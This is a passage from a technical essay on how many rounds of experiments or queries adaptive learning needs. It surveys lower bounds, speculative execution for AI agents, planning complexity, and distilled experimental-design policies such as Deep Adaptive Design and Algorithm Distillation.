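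The proof hides a list of n plus and minus signs inside the function. It divides the list into r + 1 blocks, each with a score that depends on how the queried point lines up with the block's signs. The function subtracts a larger handicap from each later block's score and returns only the highest result. An algorithm that does not know a late block's signs will almost always pick points that score close to zero on that block. An earlier block with a smaller handicap then determines the value, and the query reveals nothing about the later one. The algorithm therefore has to learn the first block before it can lower that block's score and see the second. After r rounds the last block is still unknown, and any answer chosen without it is poor. Extra guesses hardly help, because a guess would have to match a long list of random signs unusually well.

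*The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for smooth functions that may have many dips. Finding the lowest dip can be infeasible, so the goal is only to find a point where the slope is at most ε. With roughly ε⁻⁴ or more variables, this takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, even with polynomially many queries in each. Ordinary gradient descent already achieves this with one query per round.

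With a small, fixed number of variables, the outcome is the opposite. Bubeck and Mikulincer (2020), in *How to trap a gradient flow*, describe the simplest method, which queries a fine grid over the whole space in a single round. For three variables and ε = 0.001, this takes about a billion queries. If the number of rounds can grow like log(1/ε), about a thousand queries per round are enough, apart from constant factors. Zhou and colleagues give methods for intermediate numbers of rounds, and the number of queries falls quickly toward the lower figure as the number of rounds grows. Whether parallel queries can replace sequential ones thus depends on the number of variables, because covering the space with a grid is feasible in three dimensions but not in a thousand.

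Many image generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step, a trained network computes the *score*, the direction in which to adjust the picture. In *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (November 2026), Kou and Wang ask how many rounds this process takes if each round may contain polynomially many score queries and computation between rounds is unlimited.

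When outputs are made of d numbers, some well-behaved targets need at least about d^(1/3) rounds. The best known method for those targets uses about d^(5/6) sequential queries, so the true number of rounds could be much higher than d^(1/3). For boxes that are far longer in some directions than in others, the number of rounds needed is of the order of d, which a direct method achieves.

The construction again divides the problem into blocks. It relies on a trained network being accurate on average but possibly wrong on inputs that rarely occur. In Kou and Wang's examples, the network's answer about a later block is uninformative unless the queried point passes checks on all the earlier blocks. Genuine samples nearly always pass these checks, so the network still counts as accurate, but a searcher who does not know the earlier blocks nearly always fails them. The queries go to a program rather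 than a laboratory, but the algorithm treats the network as a black box, much as Albert had to treat its virtual worlds.

### Learning to act in an unknown environment

The bound most relevant to long experimental programmes comes from *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which studies a system learning to act in an unknown environment. Each attempt, or episode, consists of H actions, where H is called the horizon. In each *deployment*, the system runs a fixed policy for N episodes, and only then examines the records and changes the policy.

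In one of their examples, a new treatment policy may have to pass slow safety checks before anyone uses it, but a hospital can then apply it to many patients. The policy adjusts treatment to each patient's progress during an episode, so a deployment is a round in which each query is a whole course of treatment. The system must set N in advance, and N must be polynomial in the horizon, the required accuracy and d, the number of features that describe the environment.

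Huang and colleagues prove that the number of deployments must be at least of the order of

H / log_d (NH)

which is H apart from the logarithm. Their hard case works like a combination lock. The environment has layers, and each layer has one *core state*, where the system can choose among d actions leading to d different states in the next layer. One of those states is the next core state. The others are dead ends, from which the episode goes to one of two final outcomes by the toss of a fair coin, with no further choices.

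The one exception is a dead end in the second-to-last layer, which has slightly better odds of the good outcome. The best policy reaches that state, which requires passing through all the earlier core states. Rewards along the way are the same everywhere, so they don't help in finding the right path.

The proof supposes that someone has placed the core states at random. Before the first deployment the system has seen nothing, so its policy cannot depend on where they are. To reach layer L, an episode has to make L − 1 correct choices, each with a chance of 1/d. The chance that any of the N episodes gets that far is at most

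N / d^(L − 1)

If no episode has reached some layer L′ after several deployments, the records contain no information about which state is the core state in that layer or any later one. The chance that the next deployment gets L layers further is therefore at most N / d^(L − 1), as it was at the start.

Huang and colleagues set L to log_d (NH), rounded up, plus one, so the chance of such a leap is at most 1/H per deployment. If the number of deployments multiplied by L is no more than H − 2, there is at least a 1/e chance that no episode reaches layer H − 2. When none does, the system has to guess which of d states has the better odds, and it guesses wrong at least half the time. It therefore fails with a probability of at least 1/(2e), or about 18%.

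For example, with ten actions per core state, a horizon of 100 and 10,000 episodes per deployment, L is 7, and each deployment has at most a 1% chance of getting seven layers further. After 14 deployments, the system still has at least a 78% chance of failing (0.99¹⁴ × 0.9). With ten times as many episodes, L rises only to 8, and 12 deployments are still too few. A careful explorer with 10,000 episodes could try every sequence of four actions from the last known core state, guaranteeing four layers of progress per deployment.

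Huang and colleagues describe this limit by writing that the system can push its "information boundary" forward by only a few layers at a time. They see the same difficulty in a treatment with several stages. If the first stage does not work, patients may drop out, leaving doctors with too little data to choose a good second stage. In the video game Breakout, a player who cannot yet keep the ball in play never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

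The system needs many more deployments if each deployed policy must be *deterministic*, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. Such a policy explores only one path through the lock, however many episodes it runs. In this proof, the system is told the core states and has to find only the dead end with better odds, which may be in any layer except the last. There are (d − 1)(H − 1) candidates, each deployment can test one, and the system needs more than half that number of deployments to be reliable, so the bound is of the order of dH. With ten actions and a horizon of 100, as in the example, the system needs at least 446 deployments, even with unlimited episodes in each. A hospital can avoid this extra factor by giving different patients different treatments at random.

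With exponentially many episodes, one deployment would be enough. The system could run a mixture of enough policies to cover every possible plan, or choose its actions at random and work out afterwards how any given policy would have done. But the example has about 10⁹⁸ sequences of actions to cover, which is why the definition requires N to be polynomial.

Both bounds are close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that explores one layer at a time and needs on the order of dH deployments with deterministic policies. A second algorithm, which mixes policies, needs exactly H deployments, but it needs far more data if some parts of the environment are hard to reach under any policy.

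Some environments require several rounds of experiments even when measurements are perfect. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. Each query returns the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next, which is the information that infinitely many repeats of the test would give. Earlier work had found environments of this kind that one batch of queries cannot solve but two can. Johnson and colleagues construct harder ones, where the number of batches must grow at least as fast as log log d, where d is the problem's dimension. This growth is very slow, but it means that no fixed number of rounds is enough for every d.

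### When the bounds do not apply

All these lower bounds describe the worst case in a family of problems, for an algorithm that can learn which member it faces only by making queries. Extra knowledge makes the family smaller and can reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose the reader in pointer chasing knows that each of the ten tables adds a fixed number to the place, wrapping around to zero after the last place. One read anywhere in a table reveals its number, so the reader can find the answer with ten reads in a single round, instead of ten rounds of one read each.

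The papers give examples of such structure. Balkanski and Singer note that parallel computing speeds up minimisation when the function is a sum of many separate functions, as it often is in machine learning. Huang and colleagues observe that fewer deployments may suffice if the system can start from anywhere in the environment, or can reach every state within a few steps. If the environment's rules stay the same at every step, their bound for mixed policies falls to about the smaller of d and H. Kou and Wang's result rules out a general guarantee that assumes only average accuracy and a target spread about equally in all directions, but some parallel methods for diffusion models do better by assuming more about the scores.

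Randomness can also reduce the number of rounds. *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) considers n items that belong to unknown groups, where each query checks whether two items are in the same group. A deterministic algorithm that makes close to the smallest possible number of queries needs at least about log n / log log n rounds. Randomised algorithms can make similarly few queries in a constant number of rounds.

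Most of the bounds are also statements about very large problems, and they can be weak at ordinary sizes. Balkanski and Singer's formula for the smallest possible error is proportional to

1 / (2√(r + 1)) − (r + ½) × log n / √n

With a million variables and natural logarithms, the formula is positive only for up to ten rounds. At eleven rounds it rules nothing out, although the general theorem still holds for larger n.

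An amplified system therefore cannot beat one of these bounds by thinking longer between rounds, but it can sometimes show that the bound does not apply. A chemist who knows that reaction rates rise smoothly with temperature faces an easier search than one who must treat every temperature as a separate unknown. A model that has learned from the chemical literature may start with more such knowledge than any one chemist. Most scientific problems lie somewhere between the chain of arbitrary addresses and the chain with a known law. Determining where they lie requires records of how many rounds real projects used, because proofs about worst cases cannot settle it.

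## Preparing a response to every possible result

The coating team in the earlier example runs six rounds of tests, each with ten possible outcomes, and thinks for three days before each round. It could do all this thinking before the first test by writing a *contingency table*, a full policy that lists the next batch for every possible sequence of results.

The first batch needs one entry, because there are no results yet. The second needs ten, one for each outcome of the first, and the sixth needs 100,000:

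1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

The team will use six of these entries. It would still use only six if each round had 100 possible outcomes, which would give the table about 10 billion entries.

The size of the table therefore depends heavily on how finely the team sorts its results. Photographs of two rusted samples always differ somewhere, so the team has to group results that call for the same plan from then on. The table also covers only the results someone thought to list, so if the third batch turns blue and no entry covers that, the team has to stop and think.

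### Saving thought and saving waiting

With a finished table, the project takes 24 days instead of 42. The team no longer thinks between rounds, but it still waits for six salt baths of four days each, so the external depth is still six.

Writing the table takes far more work than it saves. At three days per entry, one team would need more than 900 years. An amplified system could work on many entries at once, but the team has to know its second batch before it can plan a third, so even with unlimited copies the table takes six stages of three days. A project that starts by writing the table needs 18 days of preparation and 24 of waiting, the same total of 42 days. The table saves time only if the team writes it during an otherwise idle period, such as before the laboratory opens, or uses it for many projects.

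While one batch is in the salt bath, ten equally good teams could each plan a response to a different possible outcome. Planning takes three days and the bath takes four, so the next plan is ready when the result arrives. The project then takes 3 + 6 × 4 = 27 days and 1 + 5 × 10 = 51 decisions. A complete table prepared in advance would save three more days but require 111,060 more decisions.

To shorten the waiting itself, the team would have to merge the six rounds into one by running every branch's experiments at once. All 111,111 batches would go into salt baths on the same day, and four days later the results would show which six the team needed. That number is an upper limit, because different branches may include the same batch.

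Running every possible follow-up experiment at once works only if they can all start on the first day, which excludes tests on gene-edited cells that the laboratory has yet to make. Some experiments also rule each other out. A doctor cannot give one patient ten alternative second treatments and see what each would have done alone, whereas a laboratory can coat 111,111 separate pieces of steel.

### Betting on the likeliest results

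Instead of preparing every branch, the coating team could use *speculative execution*, an idea from processor design. A processor predicts which instructions it will need next, starts on them early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The team could likewise guess each result and prepare only the branch that follows from its guesses. The plan still applies at the sixth batch only if all five guesses are right. If each guess is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each is right with probability 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.03.

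These figures make the method look worse than it is, because a plan that fails halfway has still saved time. Suppose the team runs all six batches of the likeliest branch at once, and the second result differs from the guess. The first two batches were the right ones to run, so the team restarts from the third, guessing ahead again. Each wrong guess adds one round, and with a probability p of guessing right the expected number of rounds is

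1 + 5 × (1 − p)

This is 1.5 rounds at 0.9 and 3.5 at 0.5. The team runs 7.5 or 13.5 batches on average and never more than 21. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for AI agents, with a deduction for the time spent guessing. It also shows that an agent that guesses only one step ahead can save at most half the time, because no more than two steps overlap.

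A predictable result carries little information. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and nine others share the rest equally, the result provides about 0.8 bits on average, compared with 3.3 bits when all ten are equally likely. A good experimenter therefore often picks tests whose results are hard to foresee. With ten equally likely outcomes, a guess is right one time in ten, so guessing reduces the expected number of rounds only from 6 to 5.5. Speculation is better suited to routine tests, which a team runs mostly to check that nothing has gone wrong.

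In practice, chains of guesses about an AI agent's actions fail quickly. In *AOSpec*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,921 recorded runs of agents doing command-line tasks. Predictions of the agent's next action were exactly right 20.9% of the time. For three actions in a row the figure was 2.4%, and for five it was 1.2%, or about once in 80 attempts, which is too rare to be a good basis for a schedule. If the guesses had been independent, five in a row would have been right only 0.04% of the time, so some stretches of work are presumably much more routine than others.

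Chen and colleagues avoid the chain by predicting a single slow command several steps ahead and ignoring the steps between. They start this command early in an isolated copy of the agent's files. If the agent later issues exactly that command, and the original files have not changed since the copy, the result is valid whatever the agent did in between. Similarly, the coating team could start a long corrosion test of bare steel on the first day if it knows it will eventually want the comparison.

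Few results are worth predicting, because the 17% of commands that ran for at least a second took up 97% of the time agents spent waiting for commands. Chen and colleagues therefore rank predicted results by probability multiplied by the time they would save. In replays of recorded runs, the whole method cut total time by 11.8% when the model generated text at an ordinary speed and by 32.5% when it was twenty times as fast. The faster model spends less time generating text, so waiting makes up more of the total.

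A team can also prepare for several results at each step. In chess games between two copies of GPT-5, Ye and colleagues had the idle player predict three moves for its opponent and start working out a reply to each. The three predictions included the opponent's actual move 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. Their analysis implies that a player should add replies in order of likelihood until the extra chance of including the actual move is no longer worth the extra computation. If the coating team planned for the three likeliest outcomes in every round, its table would shrink from 111,111 entries to 364. But if those three had a combined probability of 80% in each round, the table would still apply at the final batch in only about a third of projects.

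Predictions improve with experience. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a small model predict exactly how a simulated environment would respond to an agent. A memory of earlier tasks raised the model's accuracy from 16% to 40% on household chores and from 18% to 34% on grid puzzles and other planning tasks. Most of the gain came from a record of its own wrong predictions. Memory may help less in research, because research projects repeat much less than chores do.

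The safety rules of these systems reflect the difference between preparing a decision and running an experiment. Li and colleagues always let the agent start thinking about a predicted response, because thinking changes nothing outside the agent. They let it carry out a predicted action early only if the action is read-only, such as looking up an order. Chen and colleagues' system uses copied files, so it can also carry out actions early that make changes, but only if their effects stay inside the copy.

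### Why the table may have no short form

A table with 111,111 entries fits easily on a phone. With 50 rounds with ten possible outcomes each, the table would have more than 10⁴⁹ entries, too many for any computer to store. A planner would then need a short rule that computes the right entry when it is needed. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives strong reasons to think that some problems have no such rule.

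A *Markov decision process* is a model of decision-making in which each action moves a system from one state to the next with certain probabilities and may earn a reward. The planner knows all the probabilities and rewards in advance. If it can also see the current state, it can ignore the past, because the current state contains everything that matters for the future. The best policy is then a modest table with one entry per state for each step, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that this calculation is among the hardest polynomial-time problems to divide up, so highly parallel computing probably cannot speed it up much, and the preparation may itself require many serial steps.

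With *partial observation*, the planner sees only signs of the state, as a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease. The best action may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis conclude that an efficient on-line implementation of the best policy most likely does not exist in this case, even after an arbitrary amount of precomputation. "On-line" refers to the work done during the task, between an observation and the next action. "Efficient" means that both time and memory stay polynomial in the size of the problem. Without the limit on memory, the claim would be false, because the planner could quickly look up each action in a gigantic precomputed table.

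The conclusion rests on the assumption that two classes of problems, PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ, are different. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Many questions about long games belong to it, such as whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, and so on, the first player wins. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions with only one change of turn, namely whether there is a short x such that, for every short y, an easy check succeeds.

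Some problems with partial observation encode a long game in which chance plays the opponent. If the best policy for these problems always had a short, fast rule, one could find out whether the first player can win by asking whether some such rule wins against every sequence of replies. That question alternates only once, from "some rule" to "every sequence", so all the long-game questions in PSPACE would belong to Σ₂ᵖ. Theorists consider this very unlikely but have not disproved it. In autumn 2026 a paper listed by ECCC, an online archive for complexity theory, still described a related separation as a "widespread belief".

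The difficulty remains even if a nearly optimal policy is enough. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the result to policies within a fixed margin of the best, and to rules whose length is somewhat more than polynomial, using a different assumption of the same kind.

Even when a planner sees the entire state, a good policy may be too long to write down. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, constructs problems in which the state is fully visible but consists of many on-off variables. A hundred of them give about 10³⁰ states, too many for a table with one entry per state. Unless small circuits can solve every problem in PSPACE, some of these problems have no small circuit for even a roughly good policy. The paper contrasts this with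 colouring a network in three colours so that no neighbours match, where finding a colouring can be very hard but writing it down takes only a few lines. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for optimal policies.

The planner in these theorems knows the laws of its world perfectly from the start, so the theorems concern thinking rather than missing information. They show that preparation, however long, cannot always remove the need to think between rounds. Like the lower bounds on rounds, they describe only the worst case.

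### Planning without looking

The opposite of a contingency table is a plan that ignores results. The coating team would choose all six batches at the start and put them in the bath together, which takes six decisions and one round. But such a plan has to succeed whatever the results are, and often no such plan exists.

Finding out whether a plan that covers every possible result exists can be harder than finding a plan that reacts to observations. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed the classification of how hard it is to decide whether any plan is certain to reach the goal, for worlds described by on-off variables where the planner may not know the starting state.

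| What the planner can observe | Each action has one possible effect | Actions may have several possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

EXP stands for exponential time, EXPSPACE for exponential memory, and 2-EXP for doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Each class in the sequence PSPACE, EXP, EXPSPACE, 2-EXP contains the one before it, and each of the problems is among the hardest in its class.

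Rintanen traces the differences to two sources. If an action can have several effects and the planner can see which one occurred, the plan needs branches. If the planner cannot see the state, it has to keep track of every state the world might be in. Ten on-off variables give 1,024 states but about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of states. A plan that uses no observations has no branches, but it may have to pass through a very long series of these sets. Planning with partial observation has both difficulties, so it is the hardest case in the table. Observations can't hurt a planner's ability to reach its goal, because it can ignore them, but they greatly increase the number of plans to consider.

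If the starting state is known and every action has only one possible effect, as in a sliding-tile puzzle, the complexity of all three cases drops to PSPACE, because observation gives the planner no new information.

In Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's setting, the description lists every state separately and the number of steps is limited. Planning without observations is easier here than planning with partial observations. It is NP-complete, which means roughly that a good plan may be hard to find but is easy to check. A plan made without observations is a short list of actions, but a plan that reacts to partial observations may have no short form.

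### When a short rule is enough

Many large tables have a short form. Writing out the engineer's one-test-at-a-time search through a million power settings would take 999,999 entries. The rule "test the middle of the remaining range" replaces them all, and the engineer has to remember only the two ends of that range. Rintanen gives the example of throwing a die until it shows a six, where one line covers an unlimited number of possible sequences of throws.

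In both cases a short summary of the past contains everything that matters for the next decision. If the coating team's choice depended only on the round and the latest result, its table would need 51 entries instead of 111,111. If the choice depended on the round and the latest two results, the table would need 411.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a window of recent history is enough for a nearly optimal policy when observations are informative. Their condition compares two beliefs about the hidden state, b and b′, each of which gives every state a probability. The two beliefs also lead to different predictions about the next observation, and the condition is

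difference between the predictions ≥ γ × difference between the beliefs

where γ is a fixed number above zero. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of ½. Under this condition, two planners who start with different beliefs but see the same observations come to agree, because new evidence gradually swamps whatever they believed at first. For S states, the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most

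(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S

Old observations therefore stop mattering, and the planner can drop them. The guarantee is weak for problems of ordinary size. With 100 states and a γ of ½, it takes 143 steps to bring the bound below 0.01, and a table of every possible run of 143 results would be too large to store. Real beliefs may converge much faster than the bound requires. The condition restricts only how well the planner can observe the world, not how the world changes. A laboratory usually cannot change how steel corrodes, but it can buy a better sensor. If that makes γ large enough, the laboratory may need to keep only a few recent readings.

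Even a simple world may require a complex rule for choosing actions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) describes worlds whose workings can be computed by small circuits with a fixed number of layers, but where such circuits would need exponential size to compute each action's long-run value. A neural network that stores a policy also has a fixed number of layers, so some of the computation needed to choose an action may take more sequential steps than one pass through the network allows.

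## What distillation compresses when the original system learns from experiments

The coating team spends 18 of its 42 days deciding which samples to make. Suppose it trains a network that picks each batch within a second of receiving the previous results. The project would still take 24 days because the team has to wait for the salt bath. A complete contingency table would take just as long, but the network does not have to store an entry for every sequence of results.

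The general claim is that distillation can shorten the thinking between experimental results, but the distilled model still needs those results and at least as many rounds of experiments as the best policy. The lower bound on rounds follows almost directly from the definitions. A distilled model carries out a policy, and no policy within the resource limits can use fewer rounds than the external depth, whether a committee, an amplified system or a small network carries it out.

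The comparison is fair only if both systems start with the same information, can run the same number of tests per round and have to meet the same standard. If the network's training data include reports from earlier coating projects, it might finish in four rounds, but so might a chemist who has read the same reports. The claim also allows the network to improve on the original system. If a team takes nine rounds to do a job that requires at least six, a network trained on its records might do it in six.

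### A network that chooses the next experiment

In *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), Foster, Ivanova and colleagues trained a network of this kind. Their method, DAD, belongs to Bayesian experimental design, in which an experimenter assigns a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity θ. A model of the experiment gives the probability of every outcome y for each θ and each design ξ. In one of their tasks, θ is the position of some hidden sources, ξ is where to take a measurement, and y is the signal strength there.

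The information gain of an experiment is the drop in uncertainty about θ after the experimenter sees the outcome. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the experimenter averages over the outcomes that the model predicts. This average is the expected information gain:

I(ξ) = E[log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ)]

The first term measures how well someone who knew θ could predict the outcome, and the second measures how well someone could predict it without knowing θ. An experiment is informative if knowing θ would make the prediction much better.

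In the conventional procedure, a computer updates the probabilities for θ after each result and then searches for the design with the largest expected gain. Neither calculation can begin before the result arrives, and the next experiment has to wait for both. In the task with hidden sources, the two calculations took about five minutes per decision.

DAD trains a policy π instead, which turns the history of designs and outcomes so far directly into the next design. Because the expected gains of the single steps add up, one formula covers a whole series of T experiments with history h_T:

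I_T(π) = E[log p(h_T | θ, π) − log p(h_T | π)]

Training relies entirely on simulated experiments, and repeats three steps many times:

1. Draw a value θ₀ at random to serve as the truth, and start with an empty history.
2. Let the network choose a design, simulate an outcome for θ₀ and add both to the history. Do this T times.
3. Score how much better θ₀ explains the finished history than a set of L other random values does, and adjust the network's weights to raise the score.

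The score in the last step estimates the information gain, because the formula's second term makes the exact value too hard to calculate. With 1,023 other values, the score is log 1,024, or about 6.9, if the history rules out all of them, and zero if they explain the history as well as θ₀ does. The average score never exceeds the true information gain, and it gets closer as L grows.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The network converts each past design and its outcome into a list of numbers, adds up the lists and turns the total into the next design. This takes one run through the network's layers (a forward pass), which lasts a few milliseconds.

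Foster and colleagues compared DAD with a fixed design, which sets all T experiments at the start, and with step-by-step optimisation. The three simulated tasks were locating two sources, learning how a person weighs money now against money later, and estimating how fast an infection spreads. The gains below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and each range runs from a lower to an upper estimate.

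| Task | T | Fixed design | Step by step | DAD | Computing time, step by step | Computing time, DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | 30 | 8.8–8.9 | 8.8–9.1 | 10.9–12.4 | 2.5 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| Money now or later | 20 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0–5.1 | 25 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Infection rate | 4 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 32 minutes | 0.005 seconds |

DAD scored highest in every task, although its lead over step-by-step optimisation in the infection task was only about as large as the statistical error. All the methods ran the same number of experiments, but the fixed design needs one round, while DAD and the step-by-step procedure need T. DAD therefore learned more than the fixed design by using more rounds, and its network cut the computation needed for decisions between rounds to almost nothing.

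How much this saving matters depends on how long each experiment takes. A person answering questions about money will notice if the computer pauses for a second or more before each one. But if each measurement of the hidden sources took four days, like a salt bath, 30 of them would take 120 days, and the two and a half hours saved by the network would hardly matter. At the other extreme, the measurements in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) are 10 milliseconds apart. Recalculating the best design took up to 13 milliseconds, too long for the next measurement, whereas a trained policy took about 24 microseconds. The paper also used simulated systems, and lists physical hardware as a next step.

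A quick network can beat hours of calculation partly because the step-by-step procedure is greedy, choosing each experiment as if it were the last. Foster and colleagues give the example of placing two marks on a line to divide it into pieces as equal as possible. A greedy planner puts the first mark in the middle, so its best remaining choice is a quarter or three quarters, while the best plan uses one third and two thirds. In a test with one source on a line and two measurements, the greedy choice was to measure first at zero, the most likely position. DAD measured first at about −0.4, which is slightly worse as a single measurement but leaves the second free to search the positive side. The step-by-step procedure also has to approximate the updated probabilities for θ, and errors in that approximation lead to poor designs.

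In the task with two sources, the slow procedure took 30 rounds to learn about as much as the fixed design learned in one. A slow system can therefore waste rounds, and a network trained to copy it would probably waste them too. Foster and colleagues did not train their network to copy the slow procedure, because each training example would have required a full run of it. DAD is thus not distillation in the narrow sense of imitating a slower system, but it also produces a fast network that replaces a slow computation.

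The method requires a model that gives explicit probabilities, outcomes that are independent of each other once θ is known, and designs that vary continuously. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that the last requirement may be a problem when an experimenter has to choose from a list, such as a bank of test questions, but also mentions later work on it.

### Retraining between results

DAD's training has to cover every history that the model might generate, but a real experiment produces only one. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore pauses the experiment partway through and updates the probabilities for θ with the real results so far. It then simulates the remaining experiments from these updated probabilities and trains the network a little more on the simulations.

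In a test with one hidden source and ten measurements, a DAD network trained for 50,000 steps gained about 7.0 nats, and 2,500 further steps after the sixth measurement raised this to about 7.8. A network with only 10,000 steps of initial training matched or beat the fully trained one if the retraining came after the fourth measurement or later. Retraining worked best just past the middle, when there were enough results to learn from and enough measurements left to benefit. About a minute of computing was enough for a substantial improvement. In the money task, retraining after the tenth of 20 questions raised the gain from 4.8 to 6.7 nats.

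Retraining also helped when the model was wrong. As the real sources moved further from where training had assumed they were, DAD's information gain fell almost to zero, while Step-DAD still gained some information. This may matter more to a laboratory than the higher scores, since its models of the world are usually wrong in some way.

Hedman and colleagues also tested a plan with only two rounds, which ran a fixed first batch, paused for calculation, then ran a fixed second batch. For the hidden source, this plan was barely better than a single round (3.97 nats against 3.95) and far worse than DAD's ten rounds. But in a task about how people compare two baskets of goods, two rounds of five questions gained at least 13.0 nats, whereas DAD gained at most about 11.5 from ten rounds of one question. DAD's network had trained badly on that task, so it made poor use of the extra rounds.

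This retraining doesn't reduce the number of experiments. Step-DAD takes ten measurements in ten rounds, as DAD does, but computes more between rounds. The extra computation helps because each result shows which futures are still possible, so the computer can concentrate on those. For the coating team, a minute of retraining every four days would add almost no delay. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) notes that retraining is less suitable where the next design has to be ready immediately, and proposes a policy that can take in extra knowledge during deployment without changing its weights.

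### Fewer trials than the teacher

DAD learns to experiment from a model of the world. A system can also learn to experiment from records of another system's learning, as Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, on many related tasks and saved the whole learning history for each task, from the first attempts to mastery. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the algorithm's next action from a stretch of history that covered several attempts. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved at new tasks by reading the record of its own attempts.

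In one task, an agent starts at the centre of a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. It knows its own position but not which square is the goal, and each attempt lasts 20 steps. Training could not remove the need for trial and error. The agent can enter at most 20 new squares per attempt, so if the goal is equally likely to be in any square, the first attempt has at most a 21 in 81 chance of finding it, counting the starting square. Searching the other 80 squares takes at least four attempts.

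The transformer needed far fewer trials than its teacher, which suggests that the teacher used many more than the task required. In the dark room, the teacher ran 100 copies of its agent at once and pooled what they learned. Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately. Each copy improved quickly because it also learned from the other 99, and the transformer learned from these histories to improve at a similar pace alone. They got a similar effect with a single-agent teacher by keeping only every tenth attempt. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) warns that learning becomes unstable if the histories leave out too much.

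A student can learn this fast only because the tasks are alike. The teacher starts each task from scratch and has to discover that there is a goal square, whereas the student, a transformer, has learned this from other tasks and only has to find out which square it is. Once the teacher had finished learning, it performed slightly better than the student.

Laskin and colleagues also trained a model only on records of experts who had already mastered their tasks. It mostly failed to explore, presumably because experts who know where the goal is don't search for it. A distilled model needs to learn a good way of handling data when it arrives, which is close to what Christiano wanted from amplification.

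Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect student of this kind does. The probability that it takes a particular action is

Σ P(task | history) × P(teacher's action | history, task)

where the sum runs over all the tasks in the training distribution. In other words, the student works out from its history which task it is probably facing, then does what the teacher would do. Before the first result, it can only go by how common each task was in training. The formula also explains why students inherit bad habits. In a harder version of the dark room, where the agent must find a key and then a door, a weak teacher held back the students that copied it.

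Losing old results can make a student repeat its experiments. Ma and colleagues had models choose among slot machines 50 times, inserted meaningless steps, and then had them choose 50 more times. After the interruption, a model with a short memory had lost its early results and had to explore the machines again. Their own model, which compresses old results into a fixed-size summary, resumed where it had left off.

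Progress on wider ranges of tasks has been mixed. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, write that Algorithm Distillation remained limited on unseen tasks even after others had scaled it up, and they get better results from a rival method trained on hundreds of tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, adds that histories of learning in an unchanging world may not teach a model to notice when the world changes. Language models can learn across attempts too. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gave them three attempts at each puzzle in two tasks absent from the training data, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Models trained over several attempts learned more from one attempt to the next than models trained on single attempts. Mastermind is a pure case of external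 feedback, because a player can find out the secret code only by guessing and seeing the replies.

### Thinking that has to follow the result

Even with the best possible training, one forward pass may be too short for some of the reasoning between experimental results, because some calculations start from a result and need many sequential steps.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many important tasks require more sequential computing steps, which more parallel computing cannot replace. The paper calls a problem parallel if a network can solve it with a width that is polynomial in the size of the input and a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. It calls all other problems *inherently serial*. A transformer that answers in one pass is even more restricted, because its depth doesn't grow with the input at all.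 Like most theorists, Liu and colleagues assume without proof that some problems with polynomial-time solutions are inherently serial.

One example is Rule 110, which acts on a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine the next row, with each new cell depending on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. In general, there is no known way to find the state of a cell many rows down without working through the rows in between.

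Suppose the coating team's test result is a row of 100 such cells, and the right next recipe depends on one cell 1,000 rows below. The team cannot start the calculation before the result arrives, and it cannot prepare an answer for every possible result because there are about 10³⁰ of them. A network with a fixed number of layers will not, in general, be able to compute that cell from the result in a single pass.

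Liu and colleagues prove a similar result about decisions by constructing worlds in which even a roughly optimal policy is inherently serial to carry out. In such a world, a distilled model that acts after one pass must sometimes act badly, no matter how long it was trained.

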